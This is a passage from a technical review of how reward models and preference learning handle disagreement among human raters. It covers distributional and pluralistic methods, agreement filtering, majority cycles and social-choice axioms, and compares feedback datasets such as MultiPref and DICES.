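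Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. A language model received a summary of a real person's survey answers and estimated how likely that person was to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers fitted preference weights to each simulated person and averaged them across people. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the learned weights and this average was 63° with ordinary training and 41° with the sign estimator. The learned weights and the average ranked the two answers differently in about 13% of pairs with ordinary training and under 8% with the sign estimator.

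An angle of 41° is still a large error. Real people may differ more than these simulated ones, whose chances of preferring an answer differed by only about ten percentage points on average. Halving the method's error also takes roughly eight times as many comparisons, instead of the usual four.

Linking each person's answers would provide more information. If people compare the same pair twice, those with a one-point preference give matching answers 61% of the time and those with a four-point preference 96% of the time. A developer could use this to estimate how strongly each person feels, but only if the same strength of preference produces equal indecision in everyone. Otherwise, a careful rater with mild views would look like one with strong views. A developer could also use linked answers to sort people into groups with similar tastes. When Aouad and colleagues tried this, two groups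 gave better results than ordinary training, but accuracy fell with three or five. The sign estimator did better than all of these without knowing who had made which choice.

Scale ratings measure strength of preference more directly. If the people in the three-answer example rated each answer from 0 to 10, regression would learn the averages of 6.0, 2.8 and 2.0 and rank A first. A model can pool ratings of similar answers, so each item doesn't need many raters. But a point must mean the same to everyone, and subtracting each rater's average won't correct for a habit of using extreme marks. The ends of the scale also limit what people can express, because they may mark both a four-point preference and a hundred-point one as "much better".

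### Models that keep the disagreement

A developer can also train a model to represent the disagreement. Reward models for individuals do this if the data identify the raters. The methods in the table work without rater identities, but they use different numbers of ratings per item (K).

| Method | What the model learns | Ratings per item (K) in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | How much people's utilities for each answer vary | 1 |
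| Pairwise calibration | Several reward functions that split as the raters do | 3.5 to 10 on average |
| Disagreement margin | One score per answer, with less pressure on contested items | 1 from a person, 10 from a language model |
| Distributional alignment | The share of people who would give each answer | 100 in one dataset, survey percentages in the other |

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, where σ describes how much people's utilities differ. It predicts

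P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The model can learn σ from one rating per item because a divisive answer loses to poor answers and beats good ones more often than its mean would suggest. This relies on assumptions that comparisons can't fully test. Utilities must follow a bell curve, and people's utilities for the two answers must vary independently, even though the same person judges both.

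To test the method, the researchers used comparisons that raters had judged by one of two standards, helpfulness or harmlessness. The standard was clear from many of the prompts, so the researchers had a language model relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

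| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-value distributional model, by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value distributional model, by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the table learns the probability of each of ten possible utilities instead of a bell curve. When it ranked answers by average utility, it preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If both distributions are bell curves, the lowest 1% lies more than 2.33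 standard deviations below the mean. That cutoff is −2.5 for the harmful answer and −0.2 for the safe one, so the safe answer ranks higher.

The bell-curve version also detected the mixture of standards. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. These two standards often conflict sharply, so the test doesn't show that the method would detect subtler differences in taste.

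Pairwise calibration trains several reward models and weights them to match the split between raters. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on the shares of raters who preferred each answer, trains the next on the remaining error, and readjusts the weights after each step. If the first model prefers A, the combined prediction is 100% for A instead of 60%, so training pushes the second model towards B.

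A small number of reward models may be enough to represent a group's preferences. If a developer could draw reward functions at random from the population, k of them would estimate the share of people who prefer one response to another with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, that error would be at most 0.01, however large the population.

Having few raters per item (a small K) makes the result hard to check. If 60% of people prefer A, the share among four raters has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06, and even a perfectly calibrated set of models would appear to have that error. With forty raters, it would be 0.006. Halpern and colleagues prove that this sampling error adds the same amount to the expected error of every set of models, so a developer can still find the best set by training on enough items. In principle, even one rating per item would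 be enough for training, but not for measuring how closely the models match the population on any particular item.

A single model that predicts unanimous agreement on every pair cannot get its error below a certain minimum. On four datasets, sets of only two to four models had an error below that minimum on new prompts. The improvement levelled off at about six models. The ten ratings per item in one dataset came from AI models. The comparison also left out the probabilities from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can express a 60/40 split too.

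Developers still have to decide how to use the different reward models. One option is to train a chatbot on each and choose between the chatbots at random, in proportion to the models' weights. With a 60/40 split, a random user would get their preferred answer 52% of the time, compared with 60% if everyone always got the majority's answer. The minority would sometimes get the answer it prefers, but the majority would get its preferred answer less often.

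*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single reward model but trains it less strongly on contested pairs. It starts with one human choice per pair and has a language model judge each pair ten times. The margin, or required gap between the two answers' scores, is 1 if the ten judgments are unanimous, 0.2 if they split six to four and 0 if they split evenly. At a gap of 0.8, the loss is 0.80, 0.44 and 0.37 respectively. When the judgments split evenly, training still widens the gap in favour of the answer the person chose, but less strongly.

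The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs. Three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer, and the researchers used the average of their estimates as the population's preference. On 50 pairs from datasets the model had not trained on, the correlation between its predictions and these estimates rose from 0.38 to 0.49. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.11 to 0.59, so the gain could be chance. Ten judgments from the same language model are also a poor substitute for ten people's judgments. The researchers would have preferred several human judgments per pair but considered them too expensive.

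Distributional alignment does not use a reward model. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used 1,506 questions on political and social issues to train a small language model to give each answer to a survey question with the same probability as the public. Jo measured the error by how far the predicted shares would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones. On new questions, the average distance was 0.22 for the original model and 0.13 for the trained model. Adjusting the original model's confidence by the same amount for every question reduced the distance to 0.17, about half of the improvement from training.

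Results were weaker for questions without fixed answers, such as "Besides books, name something people read", which 100 people had answered. On new questions of this kind, the average total variation distance fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. After training on these short answers, the model also cut off about a third of its stories and often told jokes without a punchline. When trained on the survey questions instead, it became worse at general-knowledge questions.

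### What agreement filters remove

Many developers instead remove disagreement before training. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA kept only the three closest marks for each item, then dropped items where those marks spanned more than two points or averaged about zero. Most of the rise in agreement came before the near-zero items were removed. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.84 before that step and 0.88 after it, with 7,118 pairs of answers left.

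High agreement after such filtering is weak evidence of good data. If three people marked every item at random on NVIDIA's six-point scale, the rule on spread would remove 72% of the items, and agreement on the rest would still be about 0.8. NVIDIA's rule removed only 10% of items, which is better evidence that its raters agreed, although choosing the closest three of four or five marks also lowered that percentage.

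The procedure can also make a divided population look unanimous. Suppose 60% of people would mark an item 2 (the second answer is better) and 40% would mark it −2 (the first is better). With three raters, all three marks match only 28% of the time, and the developer otherwise drops the item. With five raters, at least three must agree, so the closest three marks are always identical and the developer always keeps the item. Those three marks hide the disagreement, showing only the majority's view 68% of the time and only the minority's view 32% of the time.

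The items that averaged close to zero, 22% of the total, include cases where two people slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other. Wang and colleagues excluded these items because such weak preferences might add noise to training. But the items may also be accurate evidence that two answers are about equally good. A reward model trained on few near-ties has few examples from which to learn small gaps between scores.

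Benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better of two answers would not reveal this loss, since each pair has a designated winner. A developer could find out what the filter removed by having new people rate a sample of the dropped items. Most of the new raters should agree with one another if the original disagreement came from mistakes, but they should split much as the first group did if it came from differences in taste.

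### Training on the same ratings in different ways

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling disagreement by training models on the same people's ratings. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, scoring each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings for a given quality differed in 85% of cases.

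The researchers then trained seven language models on preferences derived from the ratings, without a separate reward model. Keeping every individual rating reduced the toxicity of their answers about 53% more than using majority verdicts. Five-point ratings reduced it about 22% more than binary ones. These figures are relative, so a reduction of three percentage points instead of two would count as 50% more.

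Using individual ratings instead of majority verdicts also increased the amount of training data. Each answer had about three raters, which gave 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but at most 1,761 majority verdicts. Some of the advantage of individual ratings may therefore come from having about three times as many examples. A fairer test would compare the majority verdicts with an equally large random sample of individual ratings.

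The researchers created the binary ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so the binary dataset was smaller as well as coarser. People asked a yes-or-no question might have answered differently. Both results also concern toxicity, and a model can become less toxic without representing its raters' disagreements any better.

Who gave the ratings also mattered. Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. On emotional awareness, models trained on ratings from liberal participants improved by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on ratings from conservative participants, and models trained on ratings from White participants improved by 4.7 points more than those trained on ratings from Black participants. On toxicity, models trained on ratings from female participants improved by 3.4 points more than those trained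 on ratings from male participants. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal about toxicity, with agreement of only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a separate model for each group would still have to combine conflicting ratings.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement among people who compared the movements of simulated robots. Its reward model contains four "experts" that each score movements differently, and a network that sets each expert's weight. Robots trained with it had the highest average performance in all three groups of tasks, although no method was best on every task.

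The researchers also designed a test that retrains each reward model on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. Changing M, the number of people, also changes the variety of views in the data. The test can show whether a model handles that variety, but not whether it represents the people who disagree. The weights on the four experts depend on the movement and not on who is judging it, so the model gives a movement the same score for two people with opposite tastes.

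## When a group's preferences are logically inconsistent

A reward model ranks answers, but a group's majority preferences may not form a ranking, even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three chatbot answers A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever answer a developer picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative.

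Yes-or-no judgments on connected statements can go wrong in a similar way, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

| Rater | p: the answer is accurate | q: the answer is safe | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater's judgments are consistent, but the majority verdicts are not: most raters call the answer accurate, most call it safe, and most deny that it is both. The percentages themselves (67% accurate, 67% safe, 33% both) don't conflict. The contradiction appears only when the developer turns each percentage into a yes-or-no verdict.

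Two theorems show that a cleverer voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 covers rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options. No such rule can do all of the following:

- produce a group ranking whatever rankings people submit
- put A above B when everyone does
- order A and B only by how each person orders those two
- avoid letting one person decide everything

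Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a similar result in 2002 for connected statements such as p, q and "p and q". No rule can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, count everyone equally, decide every statement by the same method using only people's judgments of that statement, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments.

A developer therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Stanford's *Aggregation* explains that the Borda count violates Arrow's third condition because it also depends on how many options each person ranks between A and B. For the statements in the table, the developer could ask only about p and q and deduce the rest, in which case the answer counts as acceptable. If the developer asks only whether the answer is both accurate and safe, it counts as unacceptable.

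### Real cycles and sampling accidents

Some cycles exist only in the sample. Three raters can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle. Six come from sharing the three rankings above among the raters in different orders, and six from doing the same with those rankings reversed. If the raters rank at random, the chance of a cycle is therefore 1 in 18. With more raters it rises towards 8.8%. A population that ranks at random is tied on every pair, so any majority in a sample is due to chance.

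Close preferences cause similar trouble. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 55% prefer A to C, so the population's order is A, B, C. If three different people judge each pair, their majorities form a false cycle 24% of the time. With 41 people per pair, the figure is still 19%.

To establish a majority, a developer needs enough raters to rule out a tie. That number grows with the inverse square of the majority's distance from 50%, so halving the distance requires about four times as many raters. A three-answer cycle exists only if all three majorities are real, because reversing any one of them leaves an ordinary ranking. The table gives approximate numbers of independent raters, using 95% confidence for each majority.

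| Share on the majority side of each pair | Raters for an 80% chance of establishing one majority | Raters per pair for at least an 80% chance of establishing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 70 | 100 |
| 60% | 190 | 290 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,200 |
| 51% | 20,000 | 30,000 |

The first row is the best case because a consistent person can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. The three shares therefore can't add up to more than 200%, so the smallest can't exceed 67%.

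Forty consistent raters who judge all three pairs can never establish a cycle in this way. Ruling out a tie at 95% confidence requires at least 27 of the 40 to agree on each pair, or 81 votes in total. Each consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so 40 raters can supply at most 80 votes. Kagrecha and colleagues judged 40 raters sufficient for predicting how a population rates an item, but that is too few for this purpose.

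### Tracing a cycle to its source

If different people judged each pair, even a well-established cycle doesn't show whether individuals are inconsistent or only the group is. In two very different populations, two-thirds of people could prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. In the first, everyone is consistent, and a third of people share each of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings. In the second, two-thirds of people have circular preferences, and the other third have the same circle in reverse. The three shares would have to add up to more than 200% to show that some individuals are inconsistent, and even that assumes the groups that judged the three pairs had similar tastes.

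The same people must therefore judge all the connected items. They should compare each pair of answers separately, because someone who ranks all three answers or rates each on a scale cannot express a circular preference. To find a discursive dilemma, the developer must ask each person about p, q and "p and q", instead of deducing the last judgment from the others.

These people must also answer independently. If Ana sees the majority's choice on each pair and goes along with it, she will report a circular preference that she doesn't have. Dependence lowers the effective number of raters too, which makes each majority harder to establish.

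A cycle in one person's choices may still be a mistake, so the developer should repeat some comparisons. The person may also have changed standards between comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied the choices of language models and found that pooling several coherent orderings can produce cycles that look incoherent. A person who judges one pair by accuracy and the next by tone could produce a cycle in the same way.

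### What a single score does to a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 67% majority corresponds to a gap of 0.69 between two scores. To represent the cycle, the model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. But the first two gaps already put A 1.39 above C. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50/50 split on every pair, and adding raters or using a larger network would not improve it.

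*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that, if no pair of answers is tied, a scoring function that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. It also shows that any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves, so a developer only needs to check answers in threes.

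A cycle is harder to notice when its majorities are unequal. Suppose 65% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 52% prefer C to A. The average win rates are 56.5% for A, 47.5% for B and 46% for C, so a reward model that can assign any scores ranks them in that order. This ranking contradicts the 52% who prefer C to A, and a reader can't tell from the scores that there was a cycle.

Average scale ratings never form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, since ratings contain more information than rankings. But the average is meaningful only if people's scores are comparable. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each give their favourite a 5, their second choice a 3 and their last choice a 1, all three answers average 3.0. If Ben uses a narrower range and gives 3, 2 and 1, the averages become 3.0 for A, 2.7 for C and 2.3 for B. A now comes first, although nobody's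 preferences have changed.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence that cycles are common is theoretical. Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle. They also proved that, with three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. They proved this both for raters who rank answers at random and for raters who tend to favour better answers.

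In the second version's model, the share of the whole population that prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the population's preferences contain no cycles. Cycles appear only because the number of raters is finite. They are real if those raters are the whole group that the developer wants to please, but accidents of sampling if the raters are drawn from a larger group.

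Evidence from people's votes is weaker. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, and found a cycle among three low-ranked models. The 20 models form 190 pairs, so each pair had about 174 votes on average, including ties, which is too few to establish a 55% majority. The votes also came from different people with different prompts, so the cycle can't be traced to anyone's preferences.

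The top of the ranking had no such problem. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined some of the models in the same dataset and found that GPT-4 beat each of the others. Further down, the votes violated a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if one model beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third by at least the larger of the two margins. Bradley–Terry implies this condition, so the formula can fit badly even without a cycle.

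Even a single AI judge can be inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three language models as judges of long answers and found circular choices at rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Flipping a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle in 25% of complete sets of three. If B beats both A and C, no cycle is possible, whatever the result between A and C.

### Alternatives to a single score

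A model can represent cycles if it predicts each comparison directly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer several numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case, the numbers place the answer on a circle, and the preference between two answers depends on the angle between them. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, with each beating the next.

But no point on that circle beats all three, so the simplest version can't represent an excellent fourth answer that everyone prefers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this by adding an ordinary score:

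preference for A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part.

The fourth answer can then win through a high score, while the cyclic part represents preferences among the other three. On a benchmark for reward models, the combination improved accuracy by 1.23% in one small model and did particularly well on ties. This is weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, since a more flexible model can improve for other reasons. The test data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* don't show that people's preferences are cyclic either, because the researchers constructed the cycles by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness.

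A developer must also decide how the chatbot should handle a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback trains the chatbot toward a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. In the symmetric cycle, the chatbot gives each of the three answers a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects alignment to the equivalent voting method, called a maximal lottery.

Liu and colleagues show that the chatbot varies its answers only when no single answer beats all the others. If 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B, it always gives A, as would a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model and no penalty for drifting from the original language model. The method therefore protects minorities only when no answer wins overall.

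### Axioms for reward learning

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the model to score A above B if everyone prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to match the majority preference on every pair if those preferences form a ranking that the model can represent. Neither condition specifies how to resolve a cycle.

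Ge and colleagues study "linear social choice", in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features and each person's preferences also come from such a sum. They prove that Bradley–Terry training can fail both conditions in this setting, even when everyone ranks all the answers.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with a single rater and a limit on the total size of the weights to explain why training can reverse a preference. Suppose the rater values warmth twice as much as length. Answer A is one unit longer than B, while C is 0.1 units shorter than B and 0.1 units warmer. The rater therefore prefers A to C and C to B. Training puts nearly all the weight on length because that fits A's large advantages over B and C, so it ranks C below B. With many raters, their disagreements limit the size of the weights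 in the same way.

| Method | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, weighted sum of features | No | No |
| Bradley–Terry, any scores allowed | Yes | No |
| Training on majority verdicts, weighted sum | No | Yes |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted sum, evenly spread comparisons | Yes, in an idealised setting | No |

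The fourth method, Ge and colleagues' own, fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that the features and the unanimous preferences allow there, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. The method lacks separability, so two groups can separately produce the same ranking but a different one when combined. It needs only the unanimous preferences and the direction of each majority, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating by sampling. That could take hundreds of raters for pairs where opinion is almost evenly split.

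Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible scores, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They restore it by changing the data, using comparisons of equal length spread evenly over all directions in the feature space. They also note that many raters rarely agree unanimously. If each of forty raters independently has a 95% chance of preferring A, all forty prefer it only 13% of the time. Pareto optimality matters more in their own application, where the "voters" are a few written principles such as helpfulness and honesty.

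*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) allows a small correction to each answer's score and drops some majority preferences when they form a cycle. The corrected scores meet both conditions, but a developer can't calculate corrections for answers nobody has compared. A second version of the method, which uses only the weighted sum, had about 16% fewer violations than Bradley–Terry on one real dataset. Nasipuri and colleagues also found an error in Ge and colleagues' proof about Bradley–Terry, which they say can be corrected without changing the result.

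Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, aim for a chatbot that gives each answer about as often as people rank it first. The share of people who prefer one answer to another, even if known for every pair, isn't enough to work out how many rank each answer first. If half of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair is tied and nobody ranks B first. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair is still tied, but half of people rank B first.

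The shares limit how many people can rank an answer first. If only 35% of people prefer B to A, at most 35% can rank B first. Kim and colleagues take the lowest share each answer gets against any rival and give the answer a probability proportional to that share. The table applies this rule to the lopsided cycle, then changes only the share who prefer C to A.

| Method | 52% prefer C to A | 48% prefer C to A |
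|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, always giving the top answer | A 100% | A 100% |
| Nash learning | A 37%, B 7%, C 56% | A 100% |
| Population-proportional | A 39%, B 28%, C 33% | A 41%, B 28%, C 31% |

Nash learning's output changes completely over a difference that would take thousands of raters to establish, while the proportional method's output barely changes. The proportional method also satisfies a weak form of Pareto optimality, and moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes the chatbot give it less often. A group that makes up 10% of the population can't use this method to raise its favourite answer's probability above 55% by misreporting its preferences.

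In return, it gives up pairwise majority consistency and doesn't always choose an answer that beats all others. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose such an answer and also guarantee some share to every group's favourite. Their method has a setting, β, that adjusts the balance between the two aims.

They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Raising β increased the chance that people preferred the method's choice to a random film from 60% to 78%, which matched standard training. At the lowest β, every film's probability of being chosen was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, on average over repeated trials. At the highest β, that minimum was zero, as it was with standard training. In tests with language models, where an AI model stood in for the raters, the method was not consistently more proportional than a standard alternative.

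## What existing feedback datasets provide

Before recruiting their Thai raters, Kagrecha and colleagues looked for an existing dataset in which about forty people had rated each item, on a scale of about ten points, without seeing each other's ratings. None of the datasets they examined met all three requirements.

In the popular datasets for training language models, fewer than six people rated each item. Some older crowdsourcing datasets also had too few raters per item. Others, including one based on opinion surveys, had scales of only four or five points. MovieLens has a ten-point scale and more than forty ratings for many films, but its users can see earlier ratings before giving their own.

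Kagrecha and colleagues chose the figure of forty based on the aims of their experiment and "some preliminary analysis" that they don't describe, so it is not a general threshold. The rule of fewer than six raters also has exceptions. For example, Halpern and colleagues used 3,217 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with an average of 7.56 raters per comparison.

The search wasn't exhaustive either. The World Values Survey asks some questions on a ten-point scale, such as how justifiable divorce is, and usually at least a thousand people per country answer them separately. These questions meet all three requirements, but there are only a few dozen, too few to train a network like the one in the Thai experiment, which learned from about 816 items at a time.

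### The main datasets compared

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, is one of the oldest public datasets of chatbot comparisons. Crowd workers talked to a language model and rated their preference between two answers on a scale from −4 to 4 with no zero. The released files record only which answer the worker preferred.

NVIDIA's latest successor to HelpSteer2 has more raters per item. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent ratings of each pair of answers and released 40,476 pairs after filtering. They hired specialists for questions about science, programming and languages other than English. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has four ratings of each pair.

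Other projects were designed to capture differences between people. In PRISM, participants from 75 countries talked to several language models and rated the answers on a slider. For DICES, Google researchers had large panels judge whether chatbot conversations were safe. For Community Alignment, Meta asked people in five countries to choose the best of four answers. In OpenAI's collective alignment project, about a thousand people ranked four answers to each prompt so that OpenAI could compare their views with its rules for its models.

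The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from Reddit users' votes on comments, not from recruited raters.

| Dataset | Raters per item (K) | Scale shown to raters | People in the pool (M) | Answers blind | Same people rated many items | Individual ratings released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1 | 8 points | 20 people gave 80% of the ratings | Yes | Yes | Only which answer won |
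| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | 6 points | Over 6,400 | Yes | Roughly 20 to 30 items each | Only the three closest |
| MultiPref | 4 | 5 points | 227 | Yes | About 184 items each | Yes |
| PRISM | 1 | 100-point slider | 1,500 | Yes | Yes, but on their own prompts | Yes |
| DICES, smaller set | 123 | Yes, no or unsure | 123 | Yes | All 350 items | Yes |
| DICES, larger set | 60 to 70 | Yes, no or unsure | 173 | Yes | Part of the 990 items | Yes |
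| Community Alignment | 1 for most prompts, at least 10 for about 2,500 | Best of four answers | About 3,200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI collective alignment | About 17 | Ranking of four answers | About 1,000 | Yes | About 18 items each | Yes |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Unknown | Vote up or down | Unknown | No | Unknown | Only vote totals |
| MovieLens (32 million ratings) | 365 on average, very uneven | 10 points | 200,948 | No | About 159 films each | Yes |

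The numbers of items per person are averages, and a few people may have done much more than others.

DICES has enough raters per item, but they can choose from only three possible ratings. PRISM uses a very fine scale, but because participants wrote their own prompts, each item has only one rater. If Ana asks about abortion and Ben asks for a recipe, a difference between their ratings could come from their tastes, their use of the slider or the subjects they chose. PRISM therefore shows what many different people ask and how they react to the answers, but not how a population would divide over any one answer.

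Best-of-four choices and rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Someone who ranks four answers may find the first excellent and the rest useless, or may barely care about the order.

The Reddit dataset has the least information about individuals. It pairs two comments on the same post and counts the later one as preferred if it has the higher score. This corrects for the extra time earlier comments have to gather votes, but not for the influence of visible votes on later voters. The scores also hide disagreement, since a score of 100 could mean 100 upvotes and no downvotes, or 600 upvotes and 500 downvotes.

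Two datasets from 2026 discussed earlier, the emoji benchmark and *Social Signal Bench*, also relied on small panels.

### MultiPref and its panels of four

MultiPref has 10,461 items, each with a prompt and two answers. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two of the four raters for each item were experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field, and two were ordinary crowd workers. Raters chose an answer or declared a tie, and said whether their preference was clear or slight, which makes a five-point scale. They also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and explained their choices.

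Pooling items gives a developer about 20,900 ratings from each group, experts and crowd workers, which is enough to compare the groups' average tastes. The data also link ratings by the same person, so a developer can study individual habits. *RE-PO* (2025) used these links to estimate how reliable each of the 227 raters was. Most received high estimates, but the method gave noticeably less weight to a minority. Some of these raters may have been careless, and others may have had unusual tastes.

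Kaufmann and colleagues estimated the strength of each preference from the agreement among the four raters. They counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracted the losing answer's total from the winning answer's, and divided by four. If two raters clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the result is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.5. A reward model trained with this information scored 3.0 percentage points higher on a benchmark than one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it matched the Bradley–Terry model's score with about 30% fewer items.

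However, the agreement score needs all four ratings of each item, while the ordinary model used one chosen at random. With 70% as many items, a developer would therefore pay for 2.8 times as many ratings.

Four ratings provide little information about any single item. If 60% of the population prefers answer A and nobody declares a tie, four independent raters will split evenly 35% of the time, and a majority will prefer B 18% of the time. They will be unanimous 16% of the time, so some items that look uncontroversial divide the population.

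### DICES and its panel of 123

In the smaller DICES dataset, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. In many of the conversations, the person was trying to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to several questions about each conversation, including whether it was unsafe overall.

DICES has 43,050 ratings and MultiPref has 41,844, counting one overall judgment per person per conversation. Comparing them therefore shows what a developer gets from dividing nearly the same number of ratings in different ways. The table treats both datasets as random samples of people and items, and ignores ties and unsure answers. For the overall average, it uses the invented variances from the earlier budget example.

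| | MultiPref's design | DICES's design |
|---|---|---|
| Items (N) | 10,461 | 350 |
| Raters per item (K) | 4 | 123 |
| Standard error of the overall average | 0.03 points | 0.06 points |
| Standard error of the share in favour of one item, if the true share is 60% | 24 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Chance that the majority on that item is wrong | 18%, plus a 35% chance of a tie | 1% |

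Unlike MultiPref, DICES can reliably show which conversations divide people. Developers can also use it to test models that predict disagreement and to simulate smaller panels by drawing subsets of the raters. Because everyone rated every conversation, developers can tell whether an unsafe rating reflects a strict rater or an unusually unsafe conversation.

But 350 conversations are far too few to train a general reward model, and all of them concern safety. The three answers also don't show how serious people think a problem is. Someone who finds a remark slightly rude and someone who finds it dangerous may both answer "yes". "Unsure" may not even lie between the other two answers, since it can mean either a borderline case or no opinion.

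The panel is balanced by gender and ethnicity, so smaller groups have more raters than they would in a random sample. This helps with comparisons between groups, but a developer has to reweight the answers to estimate the views of the whole American population. Comparisons on a single conversation are still rough. If two groups have 25 raters each and opinion in each is evenly divided, the standard error of the difference between them is 14 percentage points.

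The larger DICES set has 990 conversations and includes raters from India as well as the United States, but each rater judged only some of the conversations.

### Why most datasets have small panels

Cost is the simplest explanation for collecting only a few ratings per item. Collecting forty ratings for each of the 40,476 items in HelpSteer3-Preference would take about 1.6 million ratings, compared with about 200,000 at five per item. Raters also had to justify each choice in one or two sentences, and many needed a relevant degree or work experience.

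Developers have good reason to spend their money on varied items instead of repeated ratings, because a reward model that predicts one average score learns more from new items. Wang and colleagues compared their dataset with eight others on quality, diversity, languages, type of annotator and commercial use, but not on the number of raters per item.

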